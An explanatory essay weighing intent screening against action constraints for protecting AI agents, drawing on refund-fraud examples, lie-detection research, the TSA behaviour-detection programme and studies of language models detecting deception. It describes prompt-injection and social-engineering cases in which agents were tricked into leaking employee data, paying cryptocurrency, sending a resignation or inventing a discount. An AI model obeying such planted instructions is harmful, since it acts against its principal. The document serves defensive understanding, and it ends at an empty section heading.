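# Should AI agents be protected by judging the other party's intent or by limiting what the agent can do?

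## Screening the counterparty or limiting the agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act, for example by sending emails, making payments or changing records. The person or organisation it works for, such as a shop or the owner of an inbox, is its principal. Everyone else it deals with is a counterparty, including customers, sellers, other agents, and whoever wrote the web pages and emails it reads. Some counterparties try to mislead the agent into harming its principal, and developers have two broad ways to protect the agent.

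Intent screening means inferring what a counterparty is trying to do and using that to decide whether to deal with them or grant their request. An action constraint limits what the agent can do, whatever the counterparty intends. Developers can combine the two, so the practical dispute is over how much to rely on each.

### A refund that never arrived

For example, an online shop might use a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A customer writes that a £60 refund due two weeks ago never arrived, and asks for the money again. The bank may have delayed the payment, the customer may have checked the wrong account, or the customer may have received the £60 and be lying to get a second refund.

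An agent that screens for intent estimates how likely the customer is to be lying. It can weigh the wording of the message, the amount of detail in the story, the customer's reaction to a follow-up question and the number of similar claims from the same account. If the estimate is high enough, the agent refuses the claim; otherwise it pays.

Under an action constraint, the shop does not need to estimate whether the customer is sincere. It needs to know whether an earlier refund went through, which it can often check in its own records. The agent may propose a refund, but separate payment software looks up the order and releases money only if the records show no completed refund. The software pays only to the card used for the purchase, and it waits for an employee's approval above a fixed sum. These checks apply to every customer, so even one who fools the agent completely gets no more than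 the rules allow.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a case from early 2026, known only from a Reddit post, in which a customer spent an hour persuading a small British business's chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, but the order system did not accept it. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The chatbot had entirely misjudged the customer, but the order system blocked the discount without having to judge the customer's intent.

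The owner still had a dispute to settle, because the chatbot had made a promise. Lawyers distinguish an agent's actual authority, which is what the principal has allowed, from its apparent authority, which is what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Hinojosa argues that companies should answer for their chatbots on the basis of apparent authority, and cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A statement alone can therefore cost a company money, and a limit on the agent's payments does not prevent this.

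### False statements, lies, harmful aims and forbidden requests

Detecting lies is not enough to tell who is dangerous, because a false statement, a lie, a harmful aim, and a request outside the agent's permission can each occur without the others.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a person lies by making a statement they believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. A customer who denies receiving the £60 because they overlooked it on a bank statement has said something false but has not lied. A customer who believes the money arrived but denies it has lied, even if the denial is true because the bank had sent the payment back.

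People can also deceive without lying. A customer who knows that the shop refunded their credit card might say, "Nothing has come into my bank account," which may be accurate but suggests that no refund was paid. Philosophers call this a palter, although some use a wider definition of lying that includes any statement meant to deceive. Under either definition, a screen that checks the sentence against the facts would pass it.

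The traditional definition of lying is awkward to apply to machines because it requires the speaker to take the addressee to be a person. By that definition, nobody can lie to a robot, but one can lie to people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a cash machine. The dishonest customer therefore lies to the shop through its agent. Commands are a more practical problem because they are not statements and so cannot be lies. An email that orders an agent to forward a file may contain no falsehood for a lie detector to find.

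Whether the other party is lying is also a separate question from whether they mean harm. A buyer who has £60 to spend but claims they can pay at most £40 has lied on the traditional definition, yet few sellers would regard them as an attacker. The American Bar Association's commentary on its conduct rules for lawyers, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, allows for this by treating estimates of price and intentions about a settlement as ordinarily not statements of material fact. Meanwhile, a thief who has taken over a customer's account can stick to the truth, giving the correct order number, address and date and then asking for the refund to go to a new card.

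Much customer conduct falls between haggling and theft. The National Retail Federation, an American trade body, and the returns company Happy Returns surveyed merchants and shoppers for *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). The report distinguishes fraud, such as sending back an empty box, from abuse, such as wearing a garment once and returning it for a full refund, and from practices that are costly but that retailers consider normal and within the rules, such as ordering several sizes to keep one. Merchants estimated that 9% of returns were fraudulent, excluding wear-once returns and orders of multiple sizes. But 62% of shoppers admitted to at least one costly, abusive or fraudulent practice, and 45% thought it acceptable to bend the rules. A shop that wants its agent to refuse people with bad intentions must first decide which of these practices count as evidence of them.

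Whether the agent may grant a request depends on the request and the principal's rules, not on the counterparty's state of mind. Suppose the shop pays each refund once and only to the original card, allows small discounts, and refunds breakages under £20 without proof. These rules apply to four customers as follows.

| Case | False statement | Lie | Harmful aim | Outside permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
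| A customer overlooks a refund and asks for it again | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A buyer understates their budget to get an allowed discount | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A thief gives true order details and asks for payment to a new card | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster reports an intact £15 mug as broken | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Prompt injection and social engineering

So far the counterparty has been a person writing to the agent directly, but many attacks arrive in material the agent reads while doing another task. Security specialists have two terms for this.

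Social engineering, the older term, means getting someone to act against their principal's interest by deception or pressure. *Social engineering*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, collects several official definitions. The narrow ones cover tricking a person into revealing information such as a password; a broader one also covers gaining unauthorised access or committing fraud by winning the person's trust. Pressure belongs in the definition too, because a customer can threaten a support worker into giving a refund without deceiving them.

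Prompt injection means putting instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent does something its principal did not ask for. The term dates from 2022. David C explains the mechanism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A developer joins the application's instructions and some outside text into one prompt, and the model enforces no boundary between them because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything so far. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it, the model may treat that line as an instruction.

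Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Engineers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from ever interpreting the input as an instruction. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can trick it into using powers the attacker lacks.

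Prompt injection has come to resemble social engineering. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early injections as blunt. An attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to any AI agent that visited it. As models became less likely to obey such orders, attackers began to present them as ordinary business. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* now defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI.

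Real-world attacks target both what agents can do and how they judge the other party. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Three months later the security company Barracuda described emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The recipient got a password-protected attachment with the password in the message, and hidden instructions could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. The sample came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

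The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with human gullibility misleading, and David C's account of the missing boundary gives one reason to be cautious about it. An employee may believe a forged letter but does not normally mistake a line in a job applicant's CV for an order from the boss. The disagreement matters less for the choice of defence, because David C also advises designers to put more weight on safeguards outside the language model that constrain actions than on keeping malicious content away from it.

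### OpenAI's case for limits, and its reliance on training

The email that OpenAI uses as its main example reads like routine office correspondence. It follows up on restructuring materials from "last Thursday's sync" and lists action items, including finding an employee's name and address. It then claims that the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to fetch employee profiles, and asks for the details to be sent to a "compliance validation system" at a public address. External researchers reported the attack in 2025. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. The result shows that a plausible memo could be enough for an attack to succeed, but it covers only one attack and one user request, so it doesn't indicate how often injections succeed in general.

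A common defence is an "AI firewall", a separate program that sorts incoming text into malicious and normal before the agent sees it. OpenAI reports that such programs usually miss fully developed attacks, and argues that spotting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. The point about context is the stronger one, because a filter that sees only the memo cannot check whether Thursday's meeting took place or whether the company has a compliance system at that address, however well it analyses the text. There is a large body of research on how well people and machines detect lies when they do have something to go on.

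OpenAI's alternative comes from how companies manage human staff. A support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards will hear from customers who falsely report a missing refund or threaten harm. The employer trains the worker but expects some of these customers to succeed, so it uses software to cap each customer's refunds. Companies protect larger sums similarly. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* lists procedures that limit the damage after an attacker has deceived one employee, such as requiring several people to approve wire transfers and confirming unusual requests through a second channel.

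By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT still relies mainly on its own judgement to resist attacks, with limits on its actions as a backstop. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, attacks fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. When an attack does deceive the agent, a second mechanism looks for private information about to be sent to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI's account may overstate how often the training works, since a company is less likely to know about attacks that succeeded unnoticed.

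OpenAI puts considerable effort into making its browser agent resist prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises the injection before settling on a final version. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent to resist these attacks. The company still considers prompt injection, like scams, unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

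This training does not fit neatly into either category. A model that has learned to disregard every instruction in an email, whoever wrote it, is not judging the author's intent. But its actions are not constrained either, since it can still act and a sufficiently persuasive email may overcome the training. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human would, but concedes that using one is not always feasible or affordable. If models improve that far, the limits will matter less. Until then, a principal has to decide which defence to rely on when the other fails.

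### How each defence goes wrong

An agent that screens counterparties can mistakenly trust a malicious one or refuse an honest one, which is a false positive. If it screens more strictly, it turns away more fraudsters but also more people whose £60 really did go missing.

A constraint can err by allowing a harmful act, as with the intact mug, or by blocking a useful one. For example, payment software that refunds only to the original card will block a refund the shop would want to make if the bank has closed that card. Tighter rules allow fewer harmful acts but block more useful ones.

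Screening and limiting differ in how much a counterparty can increase the harm from an error. A fraudster facing a screen can improve the story or keep talking, as the British customer did for an hour, and after one success can get the agent to do anything it has the power to do. A fraudster can't raise a cap in the payment software by talking to the agent. One who knows the cap can stay below it and come back, but the shop can work out in advance the most it can lose on each visit.

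The two approaches also burden different honest people, since a screen affects those who happen to resemble cheats, while a rule affects everyone whose case it does not fit. Return fees are a rough example of the second burden, because retailers charge them regardless of motive. In the National Retail Federation's survey, 37% of merchants said they had lost customers over such fees. Merchants disagreed about the effect on fraud, with 42% reporting less of it after introducing fees and 44% reporting more. A fee is a cruder tool than a check of the payment record, and a merchant's impression is not a controlled comparison, but the split is a reason not to assume that a rule works because it treats everyone alike.

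## What human lie-detection research says about cues to deception

For decades, psychologists have tested how well people can tell lies from truths when their only evidence is the speaker's words and behavior. An agent that must judge a refund claim from the customer's message alone is in a similar position. People do badly on these tests, and researchers have offered two explanations. One is that people look for the wrong signs, in which case a better-informed judge could do much better. The other is that lying leaves few signs, in which case even an excellent judge will often be wrong.

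### How often people spot a lie

The standard figures come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, researchers record 16 people who each make one statement, lasting a little under a minute. Some lie and some tell the truth, for example about their opinions or something they have witnessed. About 40 strangers then watch the recordings and decide on the spot, without looking anything up, which statements are lies. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the statements were lies, so random guessing would get 50% right.

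The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They accepted 61% of the truths but recognised only 47% of the lies. The gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. The result is statistically solid, because judges differ little from one another and the studies agree closely. But doing four percentage points better than guessing is little help to someone deciding on a single claim.

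Police officers, judges, customs officials, auditors, job interviewers and other experts were not clearly better at detecting lies than other people in 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same statements. Hearing the speaker did help. People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had both picture and sound. People who read transcripts also did better than those who watched silent video, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people given recordings with sound. An agent that reads messages therefore loses little by not seeing the customer's face.

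A few groups of judges did much better or worse than average, with scores from 31% to 73%. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) explain that such results deserve caution because speakers vary far more in how honest they look than judges vary in skill. Some people look honest and others look shifty, often regardless of whether they are lying. In one experiment, 50 people answered questions and judged each other's answers. Average accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between judges and 8 between speakers. A test that uses only a few speakers may happen to include some terrible liars, which makes the judges look more skilled than they are.

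### Brunswik's lens model

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to find out whether people fail to detect lies because they judge the signs badly or because the signs themselves are poor. The model, published in 1952, describes how people judge something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient has cancer, from cues that are only partly related to it. In lie detection, a cue is any observable feature of the speaker or the statement, such as hesitation or the amount of detail in a story.

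In the model, cue validity is how strongly a cue correlates with actual deception, and cue use is how strongly it correlates with the judge's verdict. A correlation runs from -1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. A judge does well if some cues are valid and the judge relies on them consistently, giving the most weight to the most valid ones.

People judging whether someone is lying are right to distrust vague stories, but they distrust them more than the evidence warrants. Using a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 158 cues in 120 studies, Hartwig and Bond reported a correlation of -.20 between detail and actual deception, meaning that liars gave fewer details than people telling the truth. They then compiled studies of what influences verdicts and found a correlation of -.37 between detail and judgments of deception.

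A correlation of -.20 between detail and lying is weak. Suppose that half of a set of statements are lies, and that the amount of detail follows a bell curve among both liars and honest speakers. A judge who called the less detailed half lies would be right about 58% of the time. Plenty of honest people write short messages, so this judge could mistake someone whose refund really is missing for a liar.

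Other cues have the same weakness, as these correlations from Hartwig and Bond's data show. A positive number means that people tend to show more of the cue when they are lying, or when others judge them to be lying.

| Cue | Correlation with deception | Correlation with verdicts of deception |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | -.20 | -.37 |
| More plausible story | -.11 | -.47 |
| Higher-pitched voice | .14 | .07 |
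| Nervous appearance | .12 | .30 |
| More eye contact | .00 | -.15 |
| Competent appearance | -.02 | -.59 |

In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about lying in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact. DePaulo and colleagues found no relationship between lying and eye contact, or between lying and most signs of nervousness, such as fidgeting and blushing. But eye contact also had little effect on whether people judged someone to be lying. People seem to have poor insight into how they judge honesty, and they use better cues than the ones they name when asked.

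### The lens equation

Judges do not rely on one cue at a time, so Hartwig and Bond's fourth meta-analysis examined cues in combination. One statistical formula predicts from several cues whether each speaker is lying, and the correlation between its predictions and the truth measures how much the cues reveal. A second formula predicts the judges' verdicts from the cues, and the correlation between its predictions and the actual verdicts measures how consistently the judges follow the cues. The correlation between the two sets of predictions, called the matching index, measures how closely the judges' weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best reveals lies.

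If whatever the two formulas fail to predict is unrelated, multiplying the three numbers gives the judges' accuracy, expressed as a correlation between verdicts and the truth:

accuracy = predictability of deception × predictability of verdicts × matching

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The first number on the right is the smallest, and it measures how well the cues predict deception rather than how well judges use them. If judges weighted the cues perfectly but were no more consistent, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If they were also perfectly consistent, it would reach .36, or about 65% correct under the same bell-curve assumption as before. By contrast, in 249 studies of other kinds of human judgment, the cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of .80, and the judges' accuracy averaged .56.

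Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that lie detection fails mainly because the cues are weak. Across 57 cues in their analysis, those more strongly related to lying also tended to influence verdicts more, with a correlation of .59. In the 25 samples where researchers had measured both relationships on the same speakers, the correlation was .72.

The value of .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not measure matching directly. They calculated it by dividing the accuracy found in earlier research by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of studies, and they had to assume that the two formulas' errors were unrelated. If the errors correlate as much as they do in research on other judgments, the estimate of matching falls to between .73 and .86. Even if matching is only .73, making it perfect would raise accuracy only to about .27,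 so the conclusion still holds.

The averages hide the fact that people misuse some cues. Appearing competent influenced judgments of honesty more than any other cue in the analysis, yet it was almost unrelated to lying. Only three small studies measured that relationship, however. A screen that copied human judgment could therefore turn away honest customers who express themselves badly and accept fraudsters who speak fluently.

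Stel and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* that distrust makes people deliberate, which leads them to rely on mistaken ideas about how liars behave and makes them worse at recognising truths. Levine (2021) replies in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that the popular cues are generally uninformative rather than the reverse of the truth. If so, relying on them should pull accuracy towards chance but not below it.

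Weak cues would explain why training people to detect lies has produced small improvements or none, whether it teaches them the valid cues or tells them after each verdict if they were right. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, people improved slightly whether they were trained in valid cues or bogus ones, so the benefit may have come from paying closer attention. A language model that reads the same statements has the same shortage of cues, unless it can find some that psychologists have not measured.

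The shortage is more severe for some kinds of lie than for others. Across the 59 samples behind the figure of .36, the middle half of the correlations ran from .24 to .65. Liars evidently reveal themselves much more in some situations than in others, so it is worth looking at what happens when an investigator tries to create a situation that exposes them.

### Believing people by default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, came to think that truth bias is usually sensible, even though it looks like a defect in an experiment where half of the statements are lies. He argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it is false. They consider it only when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a warning from a third party or a statement that contradicts known facts.

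*The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deception and autism, describes two thresholds. A strong enough trigger makes the listener suspend belief and examine the message. If the listener then finds enough signs of deception, they conclude that the message is a lie. Otherwise they go back to believing it.

Levine argues that believing people by default is a good policy because communication could not work if people had to verify every sentence before acting on it, and because most people are honest most of the time. If nine out of ten statements are true, someone who believes everything is right nine times out of ten, which is far better than the judges did in the laboratory. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* adds that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so the average number of lies per person overstates how often most people lie.

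Judges are better at recognising truths than lies, so their overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true. Experimenters nearly always set that share at half, which obscures the effect. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis using truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias and the implications of the 50-50 split. The 54% average describes accuracy under that split, and a shop or an inbox may receive a very different share of lies.

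Suspicious judges catch more lies but also reject more truths, so suspicion alone leaves overall accuracy roughly unchanged. Similarly, according to research summarised in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, people with trusting personalities believe more of what they hear but are no better or worse at telling truths from lies.

Liars can choose their targets, which weakens the case for trust. Bond and DePaulo observe that they should choose places where people are trusting. A high rate of honesty among past customers is therefore a poor guide to the future if fraudsters learn that the shop believes everyone. Levine accepts that trusting by default leaves people vulnerable, but treats occasional deception as an acceptable tradeoff for being able to communicate at all. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm a single successful lie can do, which differs greatly between a wrong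 answer in conversation and an irreversible payment.

### Do higher stakes give liars away?

Critics of this research have long objected that people who lie in experiments have little to lose. A student who lies to a psychologist about a film may feel no fear or guilt, whereas a criminal might show much clearer signs of lying.

The evidence gives this objection limited support. Bond and DePaulo found 42 comparisons in which experimenters varied how much the speakers wanted to be believed. Judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers were motivated, by 0.17 standard deviations. Across all the studies, accuracy was almost the same for motivated and unmotivated speakers, at 53.9% and 53.4%. Studies of serious lies, including some told by murderers, have also found detection rates within a few points of 50%.

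Motivation had a clearer effect on whether speakers seemed honest. Judges called 57% of statements true when the speakers had no special incentive, and 53% when they did. Bond and DePaulo argue that people who fear being disbelieved come to resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. If so, an honest customer who badly needs the £60 may sound more desperate, and so more suspect, than a practised fraudster.

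A more important feature of most laboratory experiments, which Hartwig and Bond point out, is that nobody challenges the liar about particular details and no outside information can expose the lie. Real investigators can ask questions and check the answers. People who remember discovering a lie rarely say the liar's behaviour gave it away at the time. They usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence, a third party or a confession.

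### Questions and evidence

Asking questions does not by itself make people better at detecting lies. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe someone who has been questioned than someone who gives the same answer unprompted, but are no more accurate. An agent may make the same mistake if it asks a suspicious customer one routine follow-up question and trusts them more because the reply is fluent.

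The methods that do work are designed to make liars and honest people respond differently. One exploits the mental effort of lying. In an experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, interviewers asked people to tell their story in reverse order, which was harder for the liars, who were already working to keep an invented account consistent. The signs of deception became more pronounced, and judges were more accurate than when they heard stories told in normal order.

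Interviewers can also withhold evidence. In a staged theft, honest participants and thieves all touched a briefcase, but only the thieves took a wallet from it. When interviewers began by saying they had found the person's fingerprints on the case, both groups gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something else, and judges could not tell true denials from false ones. In other interviews, the interviewer asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase without first mentioning the fingerprints. Many thieves said they had not been near it, which the interviewer knew was false.

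Other techniques draw out more information. Some interviewers use memory aids that help honest people recall further details, while liars have to invent theirs. In *Assessing lying about opinions*, Vrij and colleagues (2026) study a method for detecting lies about beliefs. The interviewer asks for the person's opinion and then asks them to argue the opposite side, which invites someone who lied to say what they really think. Levine reports that judges also do better when they can compare a statement with its context.

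Levine reports that good questioning has powerful effects, and that these held up in repeated experiments with high-stakes lies. These results are an exception to the low average accuracy in lie-detection research. But interview studies are prone to the instability that Levine, Daiku and Masip describe. Fifty interviewers who each question one person produce only 50 verdicts, whereas 50 judges who each watch 20 recordings produce 1,000. A high score from a single small interview study may therefore not be repeated in later studies.

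These methods also require conditions that many encounters lack. The reverse-order technique requires a person to answer on the spot, but a customer who replies by email has time to prepare or can ask a chatbot to write the story. Withholding evidence requires relevant evidence and a liar who does not know what the interviewer has. A fraudster who has dealt with the same shop before may know which records it keeps. Judging a statement in context requires someone who understands the context well enough to see what is out of place.

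Strong evidence, such as the shop's own record of the £60 refund, can make questioning unnecessary. Questioning is more useful when the record doesn't show something, such as how a parcel was damaged. It helps least against the fraudster who reports an intact £15 mug as broken, because the story is short, ordinary and hard to check.

### Behaviour detection at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport security, tried to use behavioural cues on a large scale to judge strangers in a high-stakes setting. It began testing its programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in 2003. According to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the TSA had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports by 2012. It had spent some $900 million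 on SPOT since 2007 and was spending about $200 million a year.

Officers worked in pairs and watched passengers queue at the checkpoint, usually for less than 30 seconds each. They were trained to look for 94 indicators, including signs of stress, fear and deception. They gave points for these indicators and sent passengers whose total passed a threshold to further screening, which took 13 minutes on average. During this screening, officers searched the passenger and their belongings, checked their documents and made casual conversation while looking for more signs. They called the police if the total passed a higher threshold or if they found something like a forged document.

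GAO found that the available evidence did not support using these indicators to identify threats. It cited the same research on human judgment, including the 54% average, and examined how officers applied the scoring system. Of the 25 officers it interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers were not connected with any referrals in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation in referral rates than any other factor GAO examined.

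In 2011, the TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, published a study comparing passengers whom officers chose using SPOT with passengers chosen at random. In the study, SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. High-risk passengers were those who carried forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or who were arrested.

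GAO identified several flaws in the comparison. Local managers decided whether their airports took part, and the officers knew which passengers were the random ones, so they may have searched them less thoroughly. The scoring system also favoured SPOT. Passengers chosen for their behaviour began the further screening with the points that had got them selected, while most random passengers began with few or none. The first group was therefore more likely to reach the threshold for calling the police, and an arrest required a police referral. Most of the arrests in that group were for things like outstanding warrants, drunkenness or disorderly conduct, which are weak evidence that someone intends to attack an aircraft.

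A small study of a similar programme in another country shows how such a comparison can mislead. Airport security staff were more likely to follow up on passengers chosen for their behaviour than on passengers chosen at random, but the two groups also differed in physical appearance. When the researchers compared the first group with passengers who looked similar, the difference in follow-up disappeared. They attributed the original result more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

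GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence for the indicators. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, in part because it disagreed with GAO's analysis of the indicators. Its research branch had already considered the limitations of the 2011 study and judged them minimal. TSA officials agreed that some indicators were subjective and said they were working to define them better. They suggested that referral rates might vary because airports differ in their passengers, their airlines and how readily the police respond.

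The TSA later reduced the programme's funding and cut its list to 36 indicators, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. It gave GAO 178 sources to support the new list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of them were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the indicators they were meant to support, and 28 of the 36 indicators had none. In another report, GAO noted that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of its baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but not of behaviour detection.

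## How well language models detect deception and malicious requests

Psychologists have found few reliable signs of lying, but language models might spot lies better than people do. Models are trained on far more text than any investigator could read, so they could pick up patterns of wording that nobody has measured. Researchers have tested this by asking models to identify the lies among written statements from earlier lie-detection studies.

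### Seven theories of deception as instructions

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) examined whether GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash detect deception better when given a psychological theory to work from. They used 700 statements from five published datasets: 200 hotel reviews, 200 descriptions of friends, 121 statements from court trials, and 179 interviews from two studies in which students denied cheating at a trivia game.

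Four models each judged every statement under seven theories. Each prompt set out one theory's core principles and told the model to answer "truthful" or "deceptive". In half of the runs, the model also received six passages from key publications on the theory, which a search program chose for their relevance to the statement. The runs produced 39,200 judgments in total.

The models were right 54.6% of the time, about the same as people, who average 54%. The extra passages made no difference to accuracy. A program that called every statement truthful would have done better, scoring 59.4%, because 416 of the 700 statements were true.

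| Theory in the prompt | Main idea | Accuracy | Judged truthful | Truths recognised | Lies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | Honest accounts have more detail and more complications | 58.8% | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% |
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest most of the time | 57.9% | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% |
| Verifiability approach | Liars avoid details that someone could check | 55.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% |
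| Leakage | Hidden emotions show in the face and behaviour | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% |
| Four-factor theory | Lying involves arousal, emotion, mental effort and self-control | 53.2% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 43.8% |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars break conversational norms, often by leaving things out | 52.7% | 68.2% | 67.6% | 31.0% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Liars adapt to the listener during a conversation | 50.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% |

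Changing the theory moved accuracy only from 50.9% to 58.8%, but it moved the share of statements that the models judged truthful from 32.2% to 88.1%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that each theory gave the models a different rule for judging statements when they had little information, but no more information about who was lying.

Accuracy can be misleading when most of the people being judged are honest. In one set of 112 interviews about cheating, 94 of the students were telling the truth. The models scored 73.9% on this set with truth-default theory and the extra passages, and 28.8% with interpersonal deception theory. But when they got the higher score, the models weren't distinguishing liars from honest students, since they called 86% of the liars and 85% of the honest students truthful.

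A fairer measure is the average of the last two columns of the table, which is 50% for a judge who cannot tell lies from truths. Truth-default theory scored about 51%, and four other theories scored between 49% and 52%. Instructions based on the two theories that direct attention to details did better, at about 60% and 59%. That gain is about what one would expect from the weak link between detail and honesty in the human research.

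Either bias would hurt a shop. When prompted with the verifiability approach, the models called 61% of true statements lies, so an agent with that prompt might refuse most customers whose refund really is missing. When prompted with truth-default theory, the models accepted 87% of the lies.

Levine, whose theory was among the seven, did not build the retrieval systems or calculate the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three models and judged more statements truthful.

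### Separating lies from false statements

Many earlier papers on automatic lie detection reported much higher scores. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) suspected that the programs relied on artefacts, which are features that result from how researchers collected the texts and happen to coincide with the labels.

The widely used hotel-review dataset shows how this could happen. Its genuine reviews came from sites such as TripAdvisor, while researchers paid people to invent the fake ones. A program could therefore score well by telling travellers from paid writers, without learning anything about lying in general. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the fake reviews do resemble one another. Of the ten reviews most similar in meaning to a fake one, about seven were also fake. After training on examples,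 a small Llama 3.1 model classified 92% of these reviews correctly, but only 58% of people's statements about friends and enemies.

Velutharambath and colleagues built three collections of texts, called DEFABEL, to separate what a writer believes from what is true. They asked people to write persuasive arguments about factual claims, and labelled an argument deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief. For example, if someone who thinks that camels store water in their humps argues that the humps store fat, the argument is deceptive even though the claim is true.

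In the first collection, which was in German, writers argued for an assigned claim and then reported what they believed. Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so the researchers asked about beliefs first in a second German collection and an English one. Writers chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, confirmed their choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the texts would appear in a public forum.

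Velutharambath and colleagues then looked for the usual verbal signs of lying, such as fewer details and fewer uses of "I". None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Some signs did correlate with deception in four older English datasets, but only weakly, and the direction sometimes differed between datasets. For example, a measure of how "authentic" the wording sounds correlated with honesty in opinions on subjects like abortion, but with deception in accounts of people's plans for the coming week.

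The programs followed the same pattern. Their F1 scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing here scores about 0.5. On one older set of opinions, classifiers trained on examples scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama 3.1 model reached at least 0.75 when the prompt included similar statements with the right answers. On DEFABEL, the smaller language models generally scored only between 0.53 and 0.57, even with the best prompts. The largest models in the study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did not do substantially better.

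The models also tended to treat correct statements as honest. Mistral 7B judged a writer honest for arguing, against their own belief, that camels' humps contain fat, and its stated reason was that the information was correct. It also judged a writer honest who argued that the humps hold water while knowing that they don't. It generally accepted statements that sounded plausible or confident. A claim that a £60 refund has not arrived is plausible whoever sends it, so this tendency would help a fraudster with an ordinary story.

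DEFABEL involves an unusual kind of lie, so the fall to near chance does not prove that the older scores came entirely from artefacts. Someone who writes a persuasive essay against their own view resembles a debater, and Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that the techniques of argument may hide the signs of deception. A customer who falsely reports a missing refund has to make up an event, which may leave more traces. The stakes in DEFABEL were also low, even with the bonus. But the results show that a high score on one dataset is poor evidence that a program will detect other kinds of lies.

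### Models that reason before answering

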